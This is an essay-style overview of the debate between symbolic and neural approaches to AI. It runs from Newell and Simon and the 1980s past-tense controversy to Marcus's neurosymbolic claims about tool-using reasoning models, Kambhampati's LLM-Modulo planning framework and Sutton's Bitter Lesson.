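# Symbolic and Subsymbolic AI, and Whether Reasoning Models and Agent Harnesses Are Moving Systems toward Symbolic Methods

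## Symbols, neural networks and the start of the dispute

Symbolic artificial intelligence applies explicit rules to discrete symbols, such as words, numbers or logical formulas. The form of the symbols determines which rule applies. Subsymbolic AI, also known as connectionism, stores knowledge in numerical connection weights learned from data. In practice the term now means neural networks. The symbolic approach dominated AI research from the 1950s into the 1980s. Neural networks are about as old. They came back into favour in the mid-1980s, and since the 2010s most of the field's best-known systems have used them, including the language models behind today's chatbots.

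Researchers have long disagreed about whether symbolic and subsymbolic AI are rivals, two descriptions of the same thing, or parts that a capable system has to combine. The disagreement revived when language models began to write out intermediate steps before answering, call other programs, and run inside control software. Some researchers see this as a return to symbolic methods, while others see it as another success for learning. Much of the vocabulary on both sides comes from the 1980s, when researchers used English verbs as the test case.

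### Rules and symbol systems

A symbolic program can form the regular English past tense with little more than one line, Past(x) = x + "ed". The variable x stands for any verb stem, and the rule treats all stems alike. It turns "walk" into "walked" and works equally well on "rick", a verb that the psychologist Jean Berko made up for a 1958 study of children's grammar. Irregular verbs have their own entries, such as Past(go) = went in the version that Pinker and Prince set out in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988). When a specific entry and the general rule both fit a verb, the entry applies and blocks the rule.

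Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the earliest AI programs, based a theory of intelligence on machinery of this kind. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) defines a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which are structures made of symbols; and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if it designates a process that the system can carry out. A line of computer code and the verb rule both fit this description.

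Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ...". By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false, and compared it to the biological doctrine that all living things consist of cells. The claim of necessity matters most for neural networks, because it implies that analysis will find symbols in any network that shows general intelligence.

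Many symbolic programs of the period used production rules, which have the form IF condition THEN action. The conditions refer to a working memory full of symbolic expressions. The program compares its rules with the memory, picks one whose condition matches, carries out the action, which usually changes the memory, and starts again. Two production rules cover the past tense:

- IF the goal is the past tense of x AND memory holds a past form for x, THEN output that form.
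- IF the goal is the past tense of x AND memory holds no past form for x, THEN output x + "ed".

Cognitive architectures such as Soar, which aim to model the whole mind, run on rules like these. Expert systems, which brought AI into business in the 1980s, encoded a specialist's knowledge in hundreds or thousands of such rules. MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics.

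Expert systems were expensive to build because people had to write the rules. Engineers interviewed specialists, who often could not explain how they had reached a judgment, and turned their answers into conditions precise enough for a program to match. A new rule could interfere with old ones, so maintenance grew with the rule base. The systems were also brittle. They worked within the range their builders had foreseen and failed abruptly outside it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, both defenders of the symbolic approach, recorded this complaint in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). According to the complaint, a person who only half understands a task will still do something reasonable, while a rule-based program that finds no match can usually do nothing. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the fault lay with particular programs and that better symbolic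 designs could avoid it.

### A network that learns verbs

The case for networks started from a similar comparison. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton observed that people are neither quicker nor more precise than computers, but are far better at recognising objects in natural scenes, understanding language and recalling relevant memories. They proposed that the difference lies in the kind of computation as much as in the software.

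A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit pushes another on or off. For the past tense, Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), used 460 input units to represent the sound of a verb's stem and 460 output units to represent the sound of its past tense. Every input unit had a connection to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights, and all of them started at zero. An output unit i adds up what reaches it:

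net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j

Here a_j is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 if it is off, and w_ij is the weight between the two. The unit then turns on with probability

p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net_i − θ_i)/T))

where θ_i is the unit's threshold and T, the "temperature", sets how much chance enters. If three active inputs each contribute +15, the threshold is 0 and T is 15, the unit comes on about 95 percent of the time.

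The network learns through small corrections. It receives a stem and produces an output, and the training procedure compares the output with the correct past tense, unit by unit. If an output unit is off and should be on, the procedure raises the weight from each active input unit by 1 and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit is on and should be off, the procedure does the reverse. Units that are already right keep their weights.

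A small network with eight input and eight output units shows how rule-like behaviour can come out of this. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two and swaps 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on one regular pair and the exception. After 20 presentations of each, it was getting each output unit right close to 90 percent of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 possible patterns. After ten rounds it was wrongly making the swap on 1-4-7 too, which it had mostly avoided before. After 500 rounds it handled both the regular patterns and the exception almost without error. Nobody had written the swap into the network, and no single weight contains it, because the same 64 weights produce both the regular outputs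 and the exception.

The full model uses distributed representations, in which a pattern across many units stands for each verb. Rumelhart and McClelland split each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, counting the word's edges as sounds, so "came" yields three groups. Each group switches on 16 units for combinations of phonetic features, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type, and a further set of similar units. Words that sound alike therefore share many units, and a correction to the weights for "sleep" also changes what the network does with "weep". If no verbs shared units, the network would memorise its training pairs and fail to generalise to new verbs.

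A single layer of adjustable weights has limits. It cannot, for example, detect that exactly one of two input units is on. Networks with hidden units, which sit between input and output, can do this, but the training data do not specify what a hidden unit's value should be. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, gets around the difficulty with calculus. It takes the total error E at the output, works out how E would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that reduces it:

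Δw_ij = −η ∂E/∂w_ij

where η is a small step size. For a hidden unit, the procedure collects the error signals of the units it feeds, multiplies each by the connecting weight, adds them up and scales the sum by the unit's own sensitivity to its input. It then repeats this one layer further back. The basic idea has stayed the same since, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, although the largest networks now have trillions of weights.

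### The past-tense debate

Children learning English often say "came" correctly, later switch to "comed" or "camed", and finally return to "came". Linguists had thought that in the middle stage, a child learns the rule of adding "-ed" and applies it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland got the same sequence from a neural network with no rule in it. They trained it for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it did well. Then they added 410 more verbs, most of them regular. For roughly the next 20 rounds, the network favoured regularised forms of the common irregular verbs over the correct ones, then slowly recovered.

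Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the model on 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", but also "weeped" and "clinged". For 60 of the 72 regular verbs in this set, the correct form was among its stronger responses. However, it also produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail", and for six verbs, including "jump" and "pump", no form reached the threshold to count as a response. They concluded that a "rule" may be only a description of the language, and that a child need not discover that there are rules.

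Pinker and Prince replied with a long examination of the model, and several of their objections concern its design. The network receives only the sound of a stem, so it cannot tell "ring" from "wring", although one has the past tense "rang" and the other "wrung". A system with a dictionary stores them as separate words. The network can also easily learn rules that occur in no human language, which makes it a poor explanation of why languages have the rules they do. Pinker and Prince also argued that its account of the middle stage was wrong. That account depends heavily on the jump from 10 verbs to 420, which the experimenters chose and admitted was more abrupt than a child's experience.

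The failure on "jump" probably matters most for the larger question. Someone who has the rule x + "ed" can apply it to any stem, however little it resembles stems they already know, whereas this network depends on resemblance. Rumelhart and McClelland's partial answer was that kindergarten and first-grade children in Berko's study gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 percent of the time. That result helps defend the network as a model of young children, but much less as a model of adults.

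Pinker and Prince also distinguished three ways in which networks and symbols might relate, and versions of all three persist. In "implementational" connectionism, networks supply the elementary operations from which a mind builds its rules, much as circuits supply the operations of a computer program. In "eliminative" connectionism, networks replace symbolic explanations, which remain useful only as rough summaries. On the "revisionist" position, which lies between these, a network does process symbols, but nobody would have guessed the kind of symbols and operations it uses without studying networks. Pinker and Prince read Rumelhart and McClelland as eliminativists and rejected that position. They did not hold that networks are incapable of learning the past tense, and they said in a later letter that they had never made any such claim "in principle" and were concerned with how people actually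 learn it.

After 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won the dispute. By then, many areas of language research had adopted the model's central ideas, and researchers in those areas now give more attention to the statistical patterns in what people hear and read.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Better verb networks could answer many of Pinker and Prince's objections. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a more general case, which concerns any network offered as a theory of thinking. In outline:

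1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A symbol system explains this, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules. A system that can form one of them has everything it needs for the other.
3. A network does not guarantee it. If its representations are nodes, and the only relations among nodes are causal connections, then a network can have a node for one thought and lack a node for the other.
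4. Someone could build a network whose representations do have parts and whose processes respond to how the parts fit together. But such a network merely implements a symbol system, and so it offers no rival theory of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the third step with the inference from "A and B" to "A". In a symbol system, the expression "A&B" literally contains "A", and one operation (given anything of the form P&Q, write P) covers conjunctions of any length. In the network they sketch, activity spreads from a node that stands for "A&B" to another that stands for "A". The first node has no parts corresponding to the parts of its label. Such a network could therefore draw the inference when there are three or five conjuncts but fail when there are two or four. They argue that distributed representation does not help, because spreading a node over many units gives it physical pieces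 but no meaningful constituents.

A connectionist could answer that people can build or train networks that have both nodes. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant this, but they object that it leaves systematicity as an extra assumption, when a theory of the mind should explain why every mind is systematic. They say that a symbol system is the only known mechanism that would explain it.

Their account of what makes a system symbolic requires less than its critics often supposed. The data must consist of structured symbols, and that structure must cause what the machine does next. The rules do not have to be written down anywhere, since an engineer can wire a program into a machine's circuits.

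According to Griffiths and colleagues, two kinds of reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn became common. One was that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought, and the other was that people are less systematic than the pair thought. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected to describing networks as collections of unstructured nodes, because connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure.

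Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist and the leading advocate of a "subsymbolic" level of description, gave the most developed answer in 1988. He argued that a network can have structure without copying a symbol system. In his example, subtracting the pattern of activity for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee" leaves a representation of coffee as it occurs in cups, a hot liquid touching china. The same subtraction for a can of coffee leaves something closer to dry grounds. On this view, the patterns have constituents, but these are approximate and vary with context. Smolensky also described an exact way of building such patterns, the tensor product representation, which multiplies a vector for each element by a vector for its role and adds up the results. He held that symbolic rules describe the network well under the right conditions, roughly as Newton's mechanics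 approximates quantum mechanics, a position called limitivism.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had already seen the coffee example in an earlier paper by Smolensky, and they objected to it. They used the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. This is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. If its meaning shifts with context, saying that the meanings are similar does not explain why the conclusion must follow. The objection is strong for logic and arithmetic, where approximate identity is not enough, but weaker for ordinary language, where Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted they were uncertain how far the meanings of words stay fixed.

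Griffiths and colleagues report that newer network designs alone do not solve the problem, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data can still generalise unsystematically. Large language models do much better. They combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training, and they rarely show the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted, although changes in capitalisation or spelling can still alter their behaviour in unexpected ways. This success is evidence against the view that networks cannot behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was that nothing in a network's design ensures that it will, and a network that becomes systematic only after the right training is consistent with that. Whether such a network has come to implement a symbol system depends on its internal workings.

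### Language models, reasoning models and harnesses

Most of the networks now in dispute are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a transformer processes text. It first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments. One common method divides "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the network has learned. The vectors then pass through a series of attention blocks, which update each one with information from other parts of the text. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

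A language model is a network trained to make this prediction, and the large ones learn from trillions of tokens. It writes by repeatedly choosing a next token and adding it to the text, so everything it has written so far is part of its input. A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back while working on a problem, as a person might use scratch paper. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Most of that training is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs, such as correct solutions, more likely.

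A language model by itself only produces text. A harness, also called a scaffold, is a program that runs the model in a loop and manages what it sees at each step. When the model's text includes a tool call, which is a command such as running code or searching the web, the harness executes it and feeds the result back as new text.

A language model with a harness can form the past tense in both of the ways that divided researchers in the 1980s. Given ten thousand invented verbs, it can write out the past tenses one by one, relying on its weights as Rumelhart and McClelland's network did. It can also write a line of code that adds "ed" to whatever a variable contains, which the harness then runs on the whole list.

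## The view that AI is becoming neurosymbolic

Some researchers have long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic programs, and they see that combination when a language model writes code and a computer runs it. In their view, neural networks learn well from data but do not reliably apply a rule to every case it covers. Symbolic programs apply rules reliably but do not learn well from data, so a capable system needs both. The best-known advocate is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. The computer scientists Vaishak Belle, Artur d'Avila Garcez, Luís Lamb and Subbarao Kambhampati have argued for versions of the same position. They differ over how closely to join the two parts. Marcus also claims that the leading AI companies have already begun to build neurosymbolic systems without using the name.

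### A network that copies even numbers

Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* contains the standard example. A network has to output the same binary number it receives. It trains only on even numbers, such as 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and learns to copy them. Given 1111, a person who has seen the same examples will usually answer 1111, but the network answers 1110.

The cause is how training corrects the weights. Suppose the network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit. As in the past-tense network, each correction changes only the weights from input units that are on. Even binary numbers end in 0, so the last input unit is always off and its outgoing weights never change. The correct value for the last output unit is also always 0, so every correction pushes that unit towards staying off. The network learns to copy the other digits, but this does not help with the last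 one, because each output unit has its own weights. Adding hidden units does not solve the problem, since the last output unit still has its own incoming weights and has never been trained to switch on.

The network's training examples fit the rule "copy the number" and the rule "copy all but the last binary digit, then write 0" equally well. Marcus's argument concerns which rule a learner prefers. He concluded that people use operations over variables, such as f(x) = x, which apply to any value of x, including values they have never seen. A network can have such an operation too. If one unit represents the whole number and connects to one output unit with a weight of 1, the network copies 15 as easily as 14. But Marcus held that such a network implements a symbolic operation and so is not an alternative to symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a similar argument about networks with structured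 representations.

Marcus also looked for such operations in infants. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of invented three-syllable sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga ti ga". The infants then paid more attention to new syllables in a different pattern ("wo fe fe") than in the familiar one ("wo fe wo"). Because the test syllables were new, Marcus inferred that the infants had learned a relation between positions that didn't depend on particular syllables. Connectionists responded with networks that learned the pattern, and the two sides then argued over whether those networks in effect contained variables.

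The copying example is evidence against a particular design more than against networks in general. It depends on the network having separate weights for each digit. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying in one place can carry over to another. But part of the problem remains, because if a token is never the correct answer during training, the network only learns to make it less likely.

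Variables were one of three things that Marcus thought a mind needs and the networks of the time lacked. The second was structured representation, which makes "horse rides astronaut" differ systematically from "astronaut rides horse". The third was a way to keep records of individuals separate from knowledge about kinds. Without it, he warned in 2001, a network would wrongly extend what is true of one individual to others that resemble it. He now regards hallucinations, the false statements that language models make, as an instance of this error.

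### Ways of joining networks and symbols

Garcez and Lamb represent an older research tradition that tries to connect logic and learning in one system. *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2023) describes a cycle in which engineers translate what they know about a subject into the starting structure of a network, train the network on data, and then extract a symbolic description of what it has learned. People can inspect that description, reason with it and feed it back into the network. Garcez and Lamb care about extraction because they want systems that people can hold to account, and a list of weights explains very little.

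DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018, shows how close the connection can be. In a common demonstration, the system sees images of two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. A network assigns probabilities to each image's being a 0, a 1 and so on. A logic program contains the rule that the total is the first digit plus the second. If the correct sum is 3, the program works out

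P(sum = 3) = p₀q₃ + p₁q₂ + p₂q₁ + p₃q₀

where p₀ is the probability that the first image is a 0, q₃ the probability that the second is a 3, and so on. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise this total. Nobody labels the individual digits, and the network never has to learn addition.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) survey this and other designs and call the field a "broad church". Some systems include logical rules in the training objective, which penalises a network for outputs that break them. Others keep the neural and symbolic parts separate. For example, a language model may translate a puzzle into logical formulas, which a solver then uses to work out the answer. Belle and Marcus also count AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, two mathematics systems from Google DeepMind, as neurosymbolic.

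Their case for combining logic and neural networks starts from the weaknesses of each. Logic alone needs a complete and certain description of its subject, which is rarely available, and it is poorly suited to images and sound. Networks need a lot of data, have trouble using expert knowledge that is not in the data, and often fail when conditions differ from those in training. Because they produce probabilities, they can also give answers that violate known constraints. This last weakness is the hardest to dismiss, because greater accuracy makes violations rarer but not impossible.

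Belle and Marcus admit that combining neural and symbolic methods does not automatically provide the guarantees of logic. A network trained with a rule in its objective may still break the rule afterwards, or satisfy it for the wrong reason. In the digit example, if every training pair consisted of one 0 and one 1, the network could mistake each for the other and still get every sum right. They conclude that neurosymbolic methods are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

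### Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning at Arizona State University, keeps the network and the symbolic parts separate. He thinks language models are good at suggesting plans and poor at checking them. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues therefore give the two jobs to different components:

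1. The language model receives a description of the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A translator puts the plan into the notation that the checking programs, called critics, require.
3. The critics examine the plan. "Hard" critics test whether it is correct, for instance whether each action is possible when its turn comes. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
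4. If the critics accept the plan, the system outputs it. Otherwise a controller collects their complaints, adds them to the prompt, and asks the model to try again.

Blocks World, a traditional test in planning research, illustrates the third step. The task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, and a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. The hard critic keeps a list of facts about where every block is. For each action in the plan, it checks the action's conditions against the list, then updates the list. If the plan begins by picking up block B while block A is on it, the critic reports that the first action is impossible and explains why.

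Any plan that passes is correct according to the critic's description of the problem, however unreliable the model that proposed it. People have to write or at least check that description, and if it is wrong, a plan that passes may still fail. The model may also never propose a correct plan. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved about a third of Blocks World problems by itself. With a critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, it solved 82 percent. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, leaving the logic unchanged, the same loop solved only about 10 percent. The critic worked as well as before, but GPT-4 rarely proposed a correct plan.

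*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, a 2023 study of graph colouring by Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, also gives reason to doubt that the model learns much from the criticism. The content of the feedback made little difference to the results. Most of the improvement came from giving the model more attempts and having an exact checker recognise a correct one. This supports Kambhampati's division of labour, although the fourth step looks more like repeated guessing than a conversation.

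### The argument from o3 and Grok 4

Kambhampati recommends LLM-Modulo as a design, while Marcus argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that companies with no interest in neurosymbolic AI ended up using it anyway. His examples are two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which can write Python code and have an interpreter run it. Because the interpreter is a symbolic program, Marcus classes the combined system as neurosymbolic. He also sees symbolic techniques in how such systems search through several solutions and combine the results, and in the use of rule-based programs to generate training data.

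One of his examples is a crossword grid with the rows START, TRACE, ACORN, REACT and TENTS. ChatGPT, apparently working without code, reported that the fourth column read REACT, but it reads RCRCT. o3 could build valid grids quickly when it used code. Reading down the fourth column is an operation over variables, because it takes the fourth letter of each row, whatever that letter is. A short program does this without error.

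For Marcus, the results that "seal the deal" came with the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) charts the model's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, as training compute increased. Marcus concluded from the chart that returns from training without tools were diminishing and that tools raised the scores sharply. The first conclusion is hard to judge because, as he notes, the chart's units of compute are unclear. xAI reported smooth gains from using more than ten times as much training compute.

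The second conclusion has firmer support. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4 percent on the exam without tools and 38.6 percent with them in xAI's tests. The same article reports a much smaller gain for o3, from 21 to 24.9 percent. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel, reached 50.7 percent on the exam's text-only questions.

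These figures do not isolate the effect of symbolic computation, because the tools included web search as well as Python. Web search can raise a score by finding a relevant fact or the answer itself. In its announcement of o3, OpenAI (2025) warned that models with browsing sometimes found exact answers online, and said it used website blocking and monitoring to try to prevent this. Some of Grok 4's 13-point gain may therefore reflect access to more information.

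Mathematics competitions give a cleaner test, since Python is the tool that matters. On the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, o3 scored 98.4 percent with Python. OpenAI cautioned against comparing such scores with those of models without tools, because access to a computer makes the exam much easier. Grok 4 scored 91.7 percent without tools, which left little room for tools to improve its score.

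Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI paid for but did not control, goes further and recommends ignoring the Python results on this exam. Its example is the problem of counting the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. A program can check all of the roughly 387 million triples, while a person has to find a clever argument. This is a good reason not to rank models by these scores, but it weakens Marcus's argument less, because he claims that an exact program can make a difficult problem easy.

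Marcus wrote of OpenAI's earlier code interpreter that the company was "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it". That description fits the newer systems less well, because OpenAI and xAI report that they used reinforcement learning to train o3 and Grok 4 to use tools. People built the interpreter, but the network learned when to call it and what code to write. The results support Marcus's claim that symbolic tools help, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from learning.

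### Whether Marcus changed his position

Some critics accuse Marcus of calling language models the wrong path for years and then, when they succeeded, declaring them an example of what he had wanted. His earlier writing answers part of this criticism, because it shows that he was already recommending hybrid systems before that success. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) says "I don’t think that we need to abandon deep learning", describes it as "one tool among many", and proposes integrating it with symbolic systems. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) makes a hybrid of the two the first of four steps towards more robust AI.

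The charge applies more strongly to his forecasts. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out", though he said it would not disappear completely. It did not flame out, and the systems he cited a year later as vindication were built around language models. They also divide the work differently from his 2018 proposal, which gave perception to networks and inference to symbols. In o3, the network also does much of the inference, including deciding which program to write.

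Marcus considers these systems incomplete. His essay on o3 and Grok 4 calls for much closer integration than attaching an interpreter to a language model, and suggests that keeping the language model at the core may be a mistake. The language model still writes the code and does best on problems similar to its training examples, so on an unfamiliar problem it can write a faulty program, which the interpreter will run as written. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus uses leaked source code to argue that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code is also neurosymbolic, and he again calls neurosymbolic AI only a starting point.

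The remaining three steps from his 2020 article are knowledge, reasoning and world models. By knowledge he means a large store of facts and causal principles that a program can reuse. Reasoning means drawing dependable conclusions from that store, even when information is incomplete. A world model, which he called a cognitive model in 2020, is an explicit record of the things in a situation and their relations, which the system updates as events happen. He illustrated the need for one with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Given a story in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, GPT-2 could not identify where the clothes were. Current language models easily answer questions like this, so his original examples no longer show that a network needs an explicit record. Marcus can reply that current models still make errors that such a record would prevent.

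### What researchers think

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) suggests that many researchers shared the general view. AAAI asked respondents what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques AI would need to reach human-level reasoning. About 62 percent of those who answered put it at half or more, including 25 percent who put it at three quarters or more. The other 38 percent put it at a quarter or less. In addition, 77 percent rated integrating learning and reasoning as very important.

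The survey had 475 respondents, two thirds of them mainly in academia, and only slightly more than half answered the questions about reasoning. The results appeared in March 2025, before o3 or Grok 4 was released, in a chapter that Kambhampati co-chaired. Wanting more symbolic methods did not mean insisting on formal logic, since only 24 percent thought a process must use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning, and 37 percent thought it must guarantee correct results. It is also unclear what "half" would mean in practice, because a language model that calls a Python interpreter consists of one network and one symbolic program, but the network usually does nearly all of the computing.

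## The view that learning does the work

Many machine-learning researchers attribute the recent gains in these systems to the network's training and to computation. Python, for example, changed little between GPT-4 and o3, so changes in the language cannot explain why o3 uses it better. These researchers see the hand-built parts around a model as conveniences that stronger models will not need. Supporters of this view often cite a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published five years before the first reasoning models.

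### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and argued that general methods that exploit computation win in the end. His argument has four steps:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so within slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available.
2. Building human knowledge of a subject into a system always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
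3. In the long run this approach levels off, partly because the added knowledge complicates the system and makes it less able to benefit from more computation.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, which keep improving as computation grows.

The last two steps are generalisations from history. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search. Such a program lists the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, then scores the positions it reaches and works back to the best first move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead produces about 1.5 million positions. Faster hardware lets the program search deeper. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game instead. They complained that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not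 how people played.

Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and Sutton says this work proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search at scale. Learning also mattered. A program played against itself to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is for each player.

Sutton's speech example is a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which learn from data how likely one sound is to follow another and pick the most likely sequence for a recording. The hidden Markov models won, and deep learning later beat them with even less built-in knowledge.

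Sutton's essay opposes building in "how we think we think", including simple ideas about space, objects or other agents. It allows search, learning, and any general method that lets a system discover such ideas itself. It does not oppose symbols themselves. Deep Blue's search was symbolic AI because it applied explicit rules to discrete descriptions of a board, and Newell and Simon treated search as central to intelligence in 1976. The essay's argument therefore counts against MYCIN's hundreds of medical rules and the large store of facts that Marcus wants, but much less against a Python interpreter, which contains no knowledge of medicine or crosswords. A model that writes a program to check 387 million triples of numbers is using search in Sutton's sense.

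The examples also support the lesson less clearly than the essay suggests. Deep Blue's engineers, with a grandmaster's help, hand-tuned many of the thousands of features it used to score positions. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, a built-in assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting everywhere. The lesson gives a direction for research but no threshold for how much built-in structure is too much.

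### Sutton on language models

Sutton doubts that large language models are a good example of the bitter lesson, although their supporters often cite the essay. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that they use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another case of the bitter lesson.

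Sutton's main objection is that a language model learns what a person would say, when it should learn what will happen. A reinforcement learner acts, sees the consequences and receives a reward, so it has a standard for whether an action was right. Sutton sees no such standard in a model that imitates text. He also objects that a language model does not change its weights when something unexpected happens in a conversation.

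Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that imitation gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, closer to standard planning, because the system can have the goal of finding a proof, whereas it has to learn about the physical world from experience. He granted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but said that in practice it always had been. The evidence so far favours Patel, since the strongest public systems are still language models further trained with reinforcement learning.

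Early AI researchers called search and learning "weak" methods because they relied only on general principles, and called methods rich in human knowledge "strong". Sutton told Patel that the weak methods have "just totally won". He counts symbolic methods among those that lost, because people historically filled them with knowledge by hand.

### Hinton on symbols and thought

Geoffrey Hinton thinks that thoughts consist of large vectors of neural activity, not symbols. Sentences go into a mind and come out of it, but he doesn't think this means that something like sentences lies in between. In a 2017 interview with the computer scientist Andrew Ng, he compared that inference to assuming that people must understand a scene in pixels because pixels come in.

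Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton gave the technical version of this argument in their 2015 review *Deep learning*. In a logic-based system, a symbol's only relevant property is whether it is the same as another symbol. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are different symbols, and the system needs rules to relate them. In a network, the two words have similar vectors, so much of what the network learns about one carries over to the other, as with "sleep" and "weep" in the past-tense network.

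In 1986, Hinton built a small demonstration using two invented family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The network's input was a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and its output was supposed to be the right relative. A symbolic program could do this with rules like "if y is x's mother and z is y's husband, then z is x's father". Hinton's network had no such rules. He trained it on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, and it could usually supply the four he had held back. After training, one of the hidden units that described each person distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

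The experiment shows that a network can capture a regularity that people would state as rules. But it involved only 24 people, and a defender of symbols could say that "generation" and "nationality" look rather like symbols that the network learned on its own. Reasoning models also complicate the comparison with pixels, because they write strings of words between the question and the answer, though they compute each word using vectors.

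### Harnesses and stronger models

Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, applies Sutton's argument to harnesses. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview from June 2025, he recalls that developers used to build elaborate programs that called GPT-4o many times to make it reason. Reasoning models could then reason when given the question alone, and adding those programs often made them perform worse. Brown expects stronger models to replace many of today's harnesses in the same way, and advises developers not to spend six months on something they may have to throw away. He accepts that a harness can be worth building in the meantime.

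In his earlier work on poker and other games, Brown found that letting a program search before acting improved its play as much as making it 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. Engineers had to program that search for each game, whereas a reasoning model learns how to use its extra time, for example by starting again when an approach fails. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, likewise observes that many of the most effective ways of using more computation at test time are learned.

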